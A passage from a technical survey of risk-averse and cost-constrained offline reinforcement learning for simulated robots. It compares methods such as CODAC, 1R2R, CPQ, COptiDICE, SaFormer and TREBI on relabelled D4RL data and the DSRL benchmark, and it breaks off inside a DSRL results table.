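The size of the penalties may explain much of the correlation. Each HalfCheetah step above the speed threshold has a 0.1 probability of losing 70 points, an average loss of 7. The robot earns roughly one point per step for each unit of speed, so on medium data, running at 5 earns about 5 − 7 = −2 per step on average, while running at 3.9, just below the threshold, earns about 3.9. An agent that maximizes only its average return should slow down too, unless it can run faster than about 11, far above the medium policy's usual speed.

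In the car task, speeding improves the average return but worsens the tail. Each step of speeding has a 0.2 probability of a 25-point penalty, an average loss of 5 points. The fastest agents sped for 13 steps and lost 65 points on average, but they arrived nine steps sooner, which saved 10 points per step. Only an agent optimizing for the tail therefore had a reason to avoid speeding.

A risk-neutral agent may still fail to find the slower gait that would raise its own average. Ma and colleagues ran one trained agent per method for ten episodes on HalfCheetah's mixed task. The risk-neutral CODAC agent exceeded the speed threshold on 54% of steps and the CVaR agent on 11%. But in Walker2d, the risk-neutral agent exceeded the posture threshold on 9% of steps and the CVaR agent on 15%. CQL exceeded it on 13%, but had barely learned to walk.

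CODAC avoided risk most clearly on a task outside D4RL, where a point moves towards a goal and risks a penalty of 50 at each step inside a red zone. The data came from a risk-neutral agent that often crossed the zone. Over 100 test episodes, the CVaR version never entered the zone, while the risk-neutral version spent about 108 steps there. The CVaR version had a slightly worse median return but a better mean.

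### Getting caution from a learned model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) took a different approach in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, which introduced an algorithm called 1R2R. ORAAC and CODAC use one mechanism to stay near the data and another to avoid bad luck. 1R2R uses risk aversion for both:

1. It trains several neural networks on the data to predict the next state and reward.
2. Starting from a recorded state, it lets the policy choose an action and samples several possible next states from the networks.
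3. It ranks these states by estimated value and continues from one of the worst.
4. It trains the policy on these pessimistic simulations together with the recorded data.

An action's predicted outcomes can vary because the environment is random or because the networks disagree, which they tend to do where data are scarce. Suppose each network predicts an outcome with standard deviation σ_A, the networks' average predictions differ with standard deviation σ_E, and value rises by one point for each unit of the outcome. If both follow bell curves, the CVaR at 10% is

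average value − 1.755 × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

With σ_A at 3 and σ_E at 4, the action loses about 8.8 points. Either source of uncertainty alone can make an action unattractive, but 1R2R cannot adjust its aversion to each separately. On several of the original D4RL datasets, training diverged when Rigter and colleagues removed the risk-averse sampling, so the sampling also helps control distribution shift.

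In their own version of the robot tasks, Rigter and colleagues applied random forces to Hopper and Walker2d instead of changing the rewards. They recorded new datasets under moderate and strong forces. These forces can knock the robot over, whereas a reward penalty leaves its motion unchanged. The table gives CVaR at 10% on a normalised scale, averaged over both robots and both force strengths.

| Data | 1R2R | ORAAC | CODAC | CQL | IQL | TD3+BC |
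|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 31.2 | 13.2 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 27.1 | 35.5 |
| Medium-replay | 42.9 | 7.0 | 34.4 | 31.5 | 1.7 | 29.6 |
| Medium-expert | 36.6 | 10.7 | 36.5 | 58.9 | 40.0 | 58.5 |

Rigter and colleagues describe 1R2R as the best method on medium and medium-replay data, but the averages support this only for medium-replay. CQL and TD3+BC have the best tail returns on medium and medium-expert data, even though they ignore risk. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that 1R2R may work less well on datasets from several distinct policies.

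Their currency-trading task separates the two goals much more sharply. The agent has to exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline, at a rate that changes randomly. TD3+BC had a mean of 100.4 and a CVaR of 27.0, while 1R2R had a mean of 78.8 and a CVaR of 64.0, and CODAC had a mean of 74.0 and a CVaR of 67.6.

### Caution at each step or over an episode

1R2R applies its risk measure at every step, which can make it too cautious about the episode as a whole. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with an independent 10% chance of losing 50. Applying CVaR at the 10% level to each step counts both losses in full and gives −100. Over whole episodes, both losses occur 1% of the time and exactly one occurs 18% of the time. The worst 10% of episodes are therefore the 1% that lose 100 and another 9% that lose 50, which gives a CVaR of −55.

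ORAAC and CODAC also measure risk separately in each state, using the worst part of the return still to come. Moghimi and Ku point out that this need not optimise the tail of the whole episode's return, because it leaves out the reward already earned. Their algorithms add the reward so far to the state and maximise a weighted combination of the mean and the CVaR. They tested these algorithms on the D4RL medium data with the same random penalties. Each cell below gives the normalised mean, then the CVaR at 20%.

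| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 53 / 43 | 68 / 57 | 86 / 70 |
| TD3+BC with whole-episode risk | 53 / 39 | 54 / 43 | 89 / 82 |
| IQL | 58 / 21 | 78 / 67 | 51 / 4 |
| CQL | 58 / 22 | 41 / 29 | 78 / 52 |
| ORAAC | 52 / 19 | 37 / 27 | 26 / 6 |
| CODAC | 27 / 14 | 38 / 26 | 6 / 3 |

Making TD3+BC account for risk over the whole episode raised its CVaR in Walker2d but lowered it in Hopper, where IQL had the best mean and CVaR without considering risk. Moghimi and Ku suspect that noisy estimates of the lowest quantiles caused the drop in Hopper. They also attribute part of their methods' lead over ORAAC and CODAC to the stronger algorithms they started from. In HalfCheetah, CQL had a higher mean than TD3+BC but only half its CVaR, which is evidence against a general link between the two measures.

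Other recent methods use more flexible policies. *RAMAC* (2025) combines a diffusion or flow policy with an objective that rewards both imitation and a high CVaR. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) uses a learned distribution of returns to guide a diffusion model that plans ahead, and reports the best overall results on the D4RL tasks with random penalties. Its comparison needs some care because one Hopper entry lists a CVaR of 1,021 and a mean of 1,010 for Diffusion-QL, a risk-neutral baseline. The average of the worst episodes cannot exceed the average of all episodes, so either one figure is wrong or the two come from different sets of episodes.

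Researchers are still trying to reduce CODAC's instability. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports steadier training and a better final mean and CVaR than CODAC on a simulated inventory task with a mixture of expert and random data.

### A random penalty compared with a fixed limit

The random penalty represents hazards that usually cause no harm, such as speeding. About nine in ten steps over the threshold carry no penalty in the relabelled data, so an agent has to infer the danger from the minority that do. This is harder than learning from a signal that marks every violation.

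But a penalty does not rule out violations that earn enough reward. In Hopper, a step with too much lean loses 5 points on average, so an agent that maximises its mean will keep leaning if this earns it 6 more points per step. An agent that maximises CVaR gives the penalty more weight, but it will also accept violations if the reward is large enough. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses a fixed limit for online agents in Hopper and Walker2d, and extra reward cannot make up for exceeding it. Each step over a speed threshold has a cost of 1, and the limit is 25 per episode.

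The penalised return also mixes damage with performance. A low CVaR may mean that the robot received many penalties, fell early or moved slowly, so researchers have to count violations separately. In HalfCheetah, the definition of a violation also depends on the dataset. The same robot running at a speed of 8 risks a penalty in the medium and mixed tasks but not in the expert task, so CVaR scores from these tasks do not measure compliance with a single safety standard.

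A fixed limit on average cost still permits rare episodes with very high cost. Researchers can instead apply CVaR to the cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) does this for online agents by penalising the average of the largest predicted costs. On its locomotion tasks, a variant that penalised only the mean cost also reached safe operating points. These tasks, like many of the penalised D4RL tasks, therefore do little to distinguish agents that control the average cost from agents that control the tail.

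## Adding a cost and a limit to learning from mixed data

Setting a fixed limit requires a cost separate from the reward, but D4RL's files don't include such a cost. For the walking robots, researchers can compute one from the agent's torques and the speeds of the robot's parts, which are recorded in each row. They can then train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within the limit, and compare it with an agent that ignores the limit.

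### Turning a running task into a safety task

The researcher first chooses a rule for assigning a cost to each step. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) used the torque applied at each step, because they wanted to prolong the life of the robot's motors. If the cost is the sum of the torques' absolute values, a Hopper step with torques of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2 has a cost of 1.5. Other researchers use the robot's speed, or assign a cost of 1 to every step above a speed threshold.

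The researcher then adds the cost to every row of the dataset and programs the same rule into the simulator to measure the trained agent's cost. This works only for harms that the researcher can identify from the recorded states and actions. For instance, a researcher can't add a collision cost to Hopper's data, because the robot's environment contained no obstacles.

The limit needs to be chosen as carefully as the cost rule. If it lies above every recorded cost, an ordinary offline agent that stays near the data will meet it even if it ignores cost. If it lies below every recorded cost, the agent can meet it only by behaving in ways that no recorded episode shows.

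### A safe and an unsafe policy in one dataset

In an invented example, half of the episodes in a dataset come from a safe policy, half come from an unsafe one, and the cost limit is 30.

| Way of acting | Average return | Average cost | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Unsafe policy | 100 | 80 | No |
| Copy of the even mixture | 70 | 50 | No |
| Unsafe policy in one episode of six | 50 | 30 | Yes |

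An agent that follows the unsafe policy in a fraction p of episodes has an average cost of 20 + 60p, which reaches the limit of 30 when p is one sixth. No other mix of the two policies across episodes earns more within the limit. One episode in six still has a cost of 80, because the limit applies only to the average. If every episode had to stay within the limit, the agent could use only the safe policy and would earn 40.

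Switching between the policies within an episode can do better. If reward and cost both build up evenly, an agent that uses the unsafe gait for a sixth of each episode earns a reward of 50 at a cost of 30 in every episode. If the unsafe gait gains more reward for its extra cost in some places than in others, the agent can use it only there and earn more than 50. This is stitching that accounts for cost as well as reward, and it is the main reason to train on mixed data instead of cloning the safe half.

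### Putting a price on cost

The standard way to handle the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on cost:

maximise E[R(τ)] − λ × (E[C(τ)] − 30), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between improving the policy with λ, the weight on cost, held fixed and adjusting λ. λ rises when the policy's cost is above the limit of 30 and falls when it is below. In the example, the objective is 40 + 10λ for the safe policy and 100 − 50λ for the unsafe one. The unsafe policy has the higher objective until λ reaches 1, where the two are equal, and the safe policy has the higher objective beyond that.

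The right blend exists only at that exact price, so training tends to swing above and below it. A round with the unsafe policy exceeds the limit by 50 and pushes the price up, and a round with the safe policy stays 10 under the limit and lets the price fall a fifth as far. Over a long run, about one round in six is unsafe, which is the correct proportion. But the user deploys the policy from a single moment in training, which may be the safe one or the unsafe one. Liu and colleagues' software for DSRL sets the price with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that also reacts to how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing.

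Researchers can add such a price to most offline algorithms. BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian (BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag for short) add it to BCQ and BEAR, the two methods that keep a policy close to the recorded actions. Xu and colleagues write the general recipe as a problem with two constraints:

maximise E[Q_r(s, π(s))] subject to E[Q_c(s, π(s))] ≤ l and D(π, data) ≤ ξ

Q_r and Q_c are the learned values of future reward and future cost, l is the cost limit, and D measures how much the policy's choices differ from the recorded ones.

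Xu and colleagues point out that a policy may be unable to meet both constraints on mixed data. In the example, half of the recorded episodes are unsafe, but a policy within the limit can be unsafe in only a sixth of them. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, the gap between those proportions is

(1/6) × ln((1/6)/(1/2)) + (5/6) × ln((5/6)/(1/2)) ≈ 0.24

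If ξ is 0.1, the agent is unsafe in about 28% of episodes, at an average cost of 37, even when it comes as close to the limit as it can. Deleting the unsafe episodes would remove the conflict, but also the high-reward transitions the agent needs in order to earn more than 40.

A rule that kept the policy within the data support but didn't match the recorded proportions would allow any blend. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) build on this distinction for imitation learning without reward or cost labels. They collect safe and high-performing demonstrations separately, because pooling them would hide which is which. Their agent imitates the high performers, but only within the states and actions that the safe demonstrations cover. The two sets must overlap somewhat, because the agent can't use the fast gait if it never passes through states that the cautious demonstrator visited.

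### Constraints penalised Q-learning

Xu and colleagues proposed constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) to avoid the second constraint. CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as if they were too costly, so a single test rules out both unfamiliar actions and those that are too costly.

1. Train the cost network, and push up its estimates for unfamiliar actions:

   minimise E[(Q_c(s, a) − c − γ Q_c(s′, a′))²] − α E[Q_c(s, unfamiliar action)]

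2. Train the reward network with a target that counts future reward only if the next action passes the cost test:

   target = r + γ × [Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l] × Q_r(s′, a′)

3. Train the policy with the same test:

   maximise E[[Q_c(s, a) ≤ l] × Q_r(s, a)]

The inner square brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the second step, a′ is the policy's own next action, and in the third, a is an action the policy proposes.

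To find unfamiliar actions, CPQ first trains a network to compress each recorded action into a short code and reconstruct the action from it. The codes of recorded actions roughly follow a standard bell curve. CPQ then draws several actions from the policy and treats an action as unfamiliar if its code departs from that curve by more than a threshold. The weight α stops growing once the estimated cost of the unfamiliar actions exceeds 1.5 times the limit.

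Take the robot that can step or jump, and add a recorded sprint:

| Action | In the data? | Reward value | Cost value | Value after the test, with a limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short step | Yes | 5.0 | 12 | 5.0 |
| Long step | Yes | 6.1 | 25 | 6.1 |
| Sprint | Yes | 9.0 | 60 | 0 |
| Jump | No | 8.0 | 45 (after step 1) | 0 |

The robot takes the long step. This choice does not depend on the proportions in the data, so a high share of sprints would not make the policy more likely to sprint.

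A value of 0 works as a penalty only if ordinary values are positive. Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, which isn't strictly true of the walking tasks, where a robot that barely moves can get a negative reward because using its motors is penalized. The test also counts only future cost, not cost the agent has already incurred, so it limits the rate at which cost builds up more than the total.

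Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the limit. Their proof assumes that each of these actions has a nonzero probability under the behaviour policy, so it covers rare actions but not actions the policy never takes.

### Testing CPQ on a safe and unsafe mixture

To test CPQ, Xu and colleagues built a dataset of 2 million steps for each of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost was the discounted sum of the torque. Half of the steps came from a safe policy trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an online algorithm that takes a cost limit into account, here set at 30. The other half came from an unsafe policy trained for reward alone with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also an online algorithm.

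These datasets are similar in size to D4RL's medium-expert datasets and are also split evenly between two policies, but Xu and colleagues collected new data for them. The weaker half also differs because, unlike D4RL's medium policy, the CPO policy had learned to put less strain on its motors.

The limit of 30 appears very strict compared with D4RL's data. The medium policy recorded for HalfCheetah typically applies a total torque of about 4.5 per step, which adds up to about 450 with a discount factor of 0.99. If Xu and colleagues measured torque on the same scale and used the same discount factor, their safe policy applied at most a tenth of the torque typical of that dataset.

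Each agent trained for half a million steps, with ten test episodes after every 5,000. CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while keeping cost within the limit. BEAR-Lag has one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data, and the two rose alternately until reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves zigzagged for a similar reason. An older method for constrained offline learning, adapted from problems with discrete actions, diverged on all three robots. CPQ sometimes stayed well below the limit because it misclassified some recorded actions as unfamiliar and overestimated their cost.

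The experiment also included behaviour cloning on the safe half of the data. This is the most useful comparison, since a method that does no better than this baseline has gained nothing from the unsafe half.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise this kind of dataset in *SaFormer*. Episode costs form two widely separated peaks, so safe episodes are easy to tell from unsafe ones and cloning may be enough. Building the dataset also requires a safe policy, which is what the user is trying to obtain. They add that an agent can learn only the limit that the safe policy was trained for. That objection is fair for a cloned policy, but Xu and colleagues also ran CPQ with other limits and report that it adapted to them.

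### Reweighting the data

In *COptiDICE*, Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) choose a weight for each recorded step instead of a value for each action. The weight w(s, a) is how often the new policy would visit state s and take action a, divided by how often that pair appears in the dataset. In the example, the best blend gives safe episodes a weight of 5/3 and unsafe episodes a weight of 1/3. The weighted average cost is ½ × (5/3) × 20 + ½ × (1/3) × 80 = 30, and the same calculation for the return gives 50.

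For steps, the problem is

maximise E[w r] − α E[f(w)] subject to E[w c] ≤ limit per step

The averages run over the dataset. The function f penalises weights far from 1, so α sets the degree of pessimism. A further condition makes the weights consistent with the robot's motion, so that the policy can't visit a state more often than its earlier actions would take it there. With f(w) = ½(w − 1)², the best weights are

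w = max(0, 1 + e/α), where e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s)

Here ν is a learned value for each state and λ is again the penalty multiplier on cost. A step that is better than expected under the current penalty gets a weight above 1, and a bad enough step gets 0. The agent then clones the recorded actions with these weights. Training needs only one minimisation, over ν and λ, while a method like BCQ-Lag has to tune value estimates, a policy and a penalty multiplier against each other.

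Lee and colleagues found that this version could still exceed the limit in the simulator, because it estimates cost from finite data. Estimation errors matter more for cost than for reward. An agent that underestimates every return by 10% still ranks the best action first, but one that underestimates every cost by 10% will accept a policy with a true cost of 33 when the limit is 30. COptiDICE therefore constrains an upper estimate of the cost. It looks for the small distortion of the dataset that most raises the policy's estimated cost, and requires the policy to meet the limit even then.

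Later variants of the method train faster and earn more reward, but *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that their weights no longer give correct cost estimates. The weights account for how much more often the new policy takes an action once it is in a state, but not for how much more often it reaches that state. Suppose the recorded robots entered a fast downhill stretch in one episode out of ten, and the new policy always enters it but then moves as they did. All the weights on the stretch are 1, so the estimated cost there is a tenth of the true cost. A constrained agent built this way failed completely to meet its cost limits. Kim and colleagues fixed the problem by estimating the missing state weights separately.

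### Asking for a return and a cost

A method with a fixed limit usually needs retraining when the limit changes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by extending Decision Transformer. Their version takes the cost still to come as an input, alongside the reward still to come. At test time, the user sets a target return R and a cost budget C. *CORMA* (2026) gives the updates after each step:

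R ← R − r and C ← C − c

A robot with a budget of 30 that spends 1.5 on its first step continues with 28.5.

The requested return and cost may not be compatible. In the example, no recorded episode returns 100 at a cost of 30, so a user who asks for both gives the network an input unlike anything in its training data. Liu and colleagues report that adding the cost input alone hardly ensures safety. They also made the policy stochastic and augmented the training data.

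SaFormer, Zhang and colleagues' method, handles the same problem by using the network to choose the return target. Given the remaining budget, the network proposes 128 targets and an action for each. A second network predicts the total future cost of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest target among those whose predicted cost fits the budget.

Liu and colleagues also give a way to judge how much a dataset tempts an agent to break a limit κ:

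ε = (best return at a cost of at most κ) − (best return at a cost of at least κ)

In the example, ε is 40 − 100 = −60, so an agent that maximizes reward will favor the unsafe episodes. If ε is large and positive, the episodes with the highest reward are safe, and Liu and colleagues found that ordinary offline algorithms can then be safe without a constraint. ε is only useful for comparing datasets within one task, and a few lucky episodes can distort it.

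### Sorting states by whether safety is still possible

All of these methods allow some cost. FISOR, a method by Zheng and colleagues, aims for none, and it first asks whether zero cost is still achievable from the current state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* sets out the idea and builds on it. A function h is −1 in a state without cost and 25 in a state with cost. The value of a state is the worst h that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible:

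V_h(s) = min over policies of the largest h from s onwards

If V_h(s) is at most 0, some policy can avoid every future violation, and the state is feasible. A runner just under a speed limit may be in an infeasible state if it is leaning so far forward that it must speed up or fall. Its current cost is 0, so checking only the current step would not reveal the danger.

The agent learns V_h from recorded actions with a mirrored form of the expectile in implicit Q-learning (IQL), which shifts the estimate towards the safest recorded action instead of the most rewarding one. In feasible states, the agent then seeks reward while remaining able to avoid violations, and in infeasible states it only tries to reduce the coming violation. Because these goals apply in different states, the agent doesn't need a penalty weight to balance reward against safety.

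This approach does not work with an unmodified torque cost. A moving robot uses some torque at every step, so h would be 25 everywhere and no state would be feasible. The researcher would first have to choose a threshold and count only the torque above it. The safe policy in the example, with a cost of 20 per episode, would also fail the zero-cost standard.

### Torque limits on the original D4RL data

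In 2023, two groups published tests that add costs to D4RL's own data. Zhang and colleagues relabelled the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for all three robots, setting the cost of each step to the sum of the torques' magnitudes. They sorted the episodes in each dataset by total cost and set limits at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles. The table shows how many of the four limits SaFormer met on average.

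| Data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 of 12 |
| Medium-replay | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 of 12 |
| Medium-expert | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 of 12 |

The second network, which predicts cost, accounts for much of this success. At the three looser limits, SaFormer exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 cases with this network's check and in 22 of 27 without it.

In Hopper and Walker2d, however, a low total cost can simply mean that the robot fell early. Under the lowest limit on Hopper's medium-replay data, 35, SaFormer had an average cost of 50 and a return of 39, which means the robot had barely started hopping. An ordinary Decision Transformer earned 905. On Hopper's medium data, SaFormer met the lowest limit with a return of 862 and a cost of 477, or 1.8 points per unit of torque. Decision Transformer earned 2.2 points per unit, so SaFormer wasn't hopping more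 efficiently and probably just fell sooner. A limit on average torque per step would not reward early falls in this way.

HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, which makes its results easier to interpret. Each cell gives the return, then the undiscounted cost.

| Data | Limit | SaFormer | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4,490 | 4,661 / 4,487 | 4,729 / 4,530 | 5,412 / 4,548 | 4,987 / 4,532 |
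| Medium-replay | 4,300 | 3,019 / 4,290 | 3,191 / 4,444 | 4,318 / 4,408 | 4,270 / 4,449 |
| Medium-expert | 4,300 | 11,000 / 4,297 | 4,903 / 4,469 | 9,221 / 4,370 | 5,054 / 4,479 |

Only SaFormer met the limits. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 400, SaFormer again met all three. BCQ-Lag met none, and CPQ met one and missed another by less than 1.

On the medium data, the unconstrained Decision Transformer exceeds the limit by only 0.9% and CPQ by only 1.3%, while CPQ earns 16% more reward than SaFormer. The medium policy uses nearly the same torque in most episodes, so even the 10th percentile is less than 1% below the median. The test classes SaFormer as safe and the other two as unsafe, but an engineer worried about motor wear would see little difference between them.

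On medium-expert data, the cost limit helps the agent find the better policy. At least nine in ten expert episodes have a cost of 4,266 or less, and nine in ten medium-policy episodes have a cost of 4,490 or more, so a limit of 4,300 mostly selects expert episodes. The expert runs more than twice as fast as the medium policy and uses less torque. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, ε is probably positive for this data, and an agent that maximized only reward should also have been safe.

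Decision Transformer missed the limit because Zhang and colleagues set its target return to 6,000 on every HalfCheetah dataset, although it had achieved a return of about 10,500 on the medium-expert data in tests by Kostrikov and colleagues. SaFormer's large lead on medium-expert data is therefore weak evidence that its cost inputs make an agent better at both goals.

Zhang and colleagues also tried cost limits lower than the cost of any episode in the training data. After they removed the lowest-cost episodes from HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, SaFormer exceeded a limit of 3,700 with a cost of 4,046. Another 200 episodes in the simulator brought the cost down to 3,656, but a user with only recorded data couldn't run those episodes.

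### Speed limits on the original D4RL data

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, used the same nine datasets with the robot's speed as the cost. Their method, TREBI, is designed to keep the cost of every episode within its budget, not just the average cost. It trains a diffusion model to generate short plans that resemble the recorded motion. At each step, it steers a plan towards higher reward if the predicted cost fits the remaining budget, and towards lower cost as well if it doesn't. The robot carries out the plan's first action and then plans again.

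The theory behind it shows how much safe data such a strict limit requires. A policy can stay within a divergence of ε₀ from the data and keep every episode in budget if

share of recorded episodes within the budget ≥ e^(−ε₀)

In the even mixture of safe and unsafe episodes, that share is ½, so ε₀ must be at least 0.69. Meeting the limit only on average required an ε₀ of 0.24.

For each dataset, Lin and colleagues ran their planner without the constraint and used its discounted cost as the maximum budget. They then tested budgets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of that maximum.

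| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 414 | 384 | 731 |
| Hopper | 130 | 140 | 169 |
| Walker2d | 160 | 160 | 234 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that keeps a constant speed v for 1,000 steps has a cost of about 100v. The 40% budget in HalfCheetah therefore corresponds to a speed of about 1.5 on medium-replay data and 2.9 on medium-expert data, so the same percentage does not mean the same level of safety. The discount also puts 95% of the weight on the first 300 steps, so a robot that starts slowly can run much faster later and stay within its budget.

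When the budget was at least 60% of the maximum, TREBI kept nearly every episode within it on all nine datasets. The costs of BCQ-Lag, CPQ and two other versions of BCQ varied widely and often exceeded low budgets by a large margin, even though Lin and colleagues retrained BCQ-Lag and CPQ for each budget and trained TREBI only once. On some of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, no method kept even its average cost within budget at 20% and 40%. TREBI did better at these low budgets on medium-replay data than on the other two mixtures. Medium-replay data includes poor episodes from early in training, when the recorded agent moved slowly, and these are the only examples of low-speed behaviour. Medium and medium-expert data contain few slow episodes.

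In a trial on a live advertising platform, TREBI broke the constraint in 14.7% of cases, compared with 18.7% to 22.9% for the other methods. TREBI's guarantee for every episode assumes accurate cost predictions, which it did not have in this trial.

More recent comparisons, such as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still include CPQ, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag but run them on DSRL, which comes with its own costs. On relabelled D4RL data, the choice of cost rule can reverse which episodes count as unsafe. In HalfCheetah, the expert policy runs at a speed of more than 10 and the medium policy at about 5. The expert's episodes are therefore the unsafe half of the medium-expert dataset under a speed limit of 6, but the safe half under the torque limit of 4,300.

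## DSRL, the D4RL-styled benchmark with recorded costs

DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) sets the cost rule for each task, so researchers do not have to choose their own. Liu and colleagues released it in 2023 with 38 tasks and a dataset for each. They also published results for seven methods on all the tasks, and later papers have often copied these results as baselines.

### What DSRL keeps and what it adds

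DSRL has nearly the same programming interface and data format as D4RL, but each dataset also includes an array of costs. The simulator also returns a cost at each step, so researchers can measure a trained agent's violations directly. Two companion packages contain the online algorithms that produced most of the data and the offline algorithms that Liu and colleagues compared.

| Simulator | Tasks | What the agent does | Recorded episodes | Maximum steps per episode |
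|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, navigation | 16 | Steers a point robot or car to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles | 40,310 | 500 or 1,000 |
| SafetyGymnasium, velocity | 5 | Makes Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant or Swimmer move forward under a speed limit | 11,399 | 1,000 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | Makes a ball, car, drone or ant run between boundaries or circle inside a safe region | 14,498 | 100 to 500 |
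| MetaDrive | 9 | Drives a car on easy, medium or hard roads in three densities of traffic | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The costs cover more than speed and torque. In MetaDrive, for example, the agent incurs a cost for colliding, leaving the road or speeding.

### Episodes recorded under many cost limits

DSRL's agents differ mainly in how much cost they were allowed, whereas the agents behind D4RL's walking datasets differ in skill and all pursued reward alone. For the SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym tasks, Liu and colleagues trained agents with several safe online algorithms, gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training, and recorded the episodes. They kept some randomness in the agents' actions throughout, because an agent that settles on one way of acting too early may not adapt when the limit changes.

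They then plotted every episode by its total cost and its return. Trained agents produce many similar episodes, which crowded some regions of the plot, so a density filter removed some of the episodes there. This changes the mix of low-cost and high-cost episodes. Suppose 900 episodes have a cost of 20 and 100 have a cost of 100, for an average of 28. If the filter keeps only 100 of the episodes with a cost of 20, the average rises to 60. An agent that imitates all the remaining data then learns from a much less safe set than the original recordings.

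The result is a broad spread of episodes, unlike D4RL's medium-expert data or the two-policy mixture that Xu and colleagues built. Safe episodes are harder to pick out because many episodes lie just above or below any limit a user might choose.

MetaDrive's data come instead from a rule-based driver that drove with varying degrees of aggressiveness. This driver was the intelligent driver model, which D4RL also used for traffic.

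In the velocity and BulletSafetyGym tasks, which involve little chance, the highest returns generally rise with cost. The pattern is weaker in the goal, button and push tasks, because the layout is random. If nothing stands between the robot and its goal, even a careless agent can earn a high return at no cost. A method that imitates the best safe episodes may therefore learn partly from lucky layouts. Liu and colleagues note that the trade-off between return and cost reappears when they average each trained policy's results over many episodes.

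### Filters that make a dataset harder

Researchers can modify each dataset with three kinds of filter. The filters are deterministic, so two teams using the same settings get the same data.

A density filter keeps only part of the data, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, most methods had lower costs when they trained on more episodes. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data, while the results of the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which takes a target return and a cost budget as inputs, changed little.

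A second filter removes the episodes in one region of the cost-reward plot. One ready-made version deletes the higher-return half of the low-cost episodes, leaving a "tempting" dataset in which a high return nearly always comes with a high cost. Agents trained on such data in BulletSafetyGym usually earned more reward and incurred more cost. Deleting the higher-return half of the high-cost episodes, as another version does, tended to make the agents safer. Researchers can use the same filter to divide one task's data into safe and unsafe episodes.

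The third filter adds misleading episodes by relabelling up to 10% of the high-cost episodes with a low cost and a high return. This is a severe test, because the false labels describe the behaviour that a constrained agent is trained to produce. CPQ lost much of its reward in SafetyGymnasium under this filter, and its cost rose.

### Two scores and a pass mark

DSRL reports reward and cost separately:

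normalised reward = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

normalised cost = (total cost + ε) / (cost limit + ε)

The lowest and highest returns are fixed for each task, so a filter does not change the scale. The small constant ε only prevents division by zero when the limit is 0. Liu and colleagues multiply the reward by 100 in their formula but report fractions in their results, so a reward of 0.5 is halfway between the lowest and highest returns.

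An agent counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. A total cost of 30 gives 1.5 under a limit of 20, which is unsafe, and 0.75 under a limit of 40, which is safe. A normalised reward of 1 matches the highest recorded return for the task, even if the episode that earned it broke the cost limit, so a safe agent may be unable to reach 1.

In the standard test, researchers apply three cost limits to each task: 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. They train each method three times per limit and run 20 test episodes per trained agent, so each published figure is an average over 180 episodes. For an agent that behaves the same way under every limit, a normalised cost of 1 corresponds to a total cost of about 34 in SafetyGymnasium and 17 in the other two.

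### The results from 2023

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues averaged results over 15 of the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks. Behaviour cloning on all the data had a reward of 0.34 and a cost of 2.30. Cloning only the episodes within the cost limit gave a reward of 0.27 and a cost of 0.60, so discarding the unsafe data cut the cost by about three quarters and the reward by about a fifth. The next table covers all 38 tasks, and each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

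| Method | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Cloning, safe data | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
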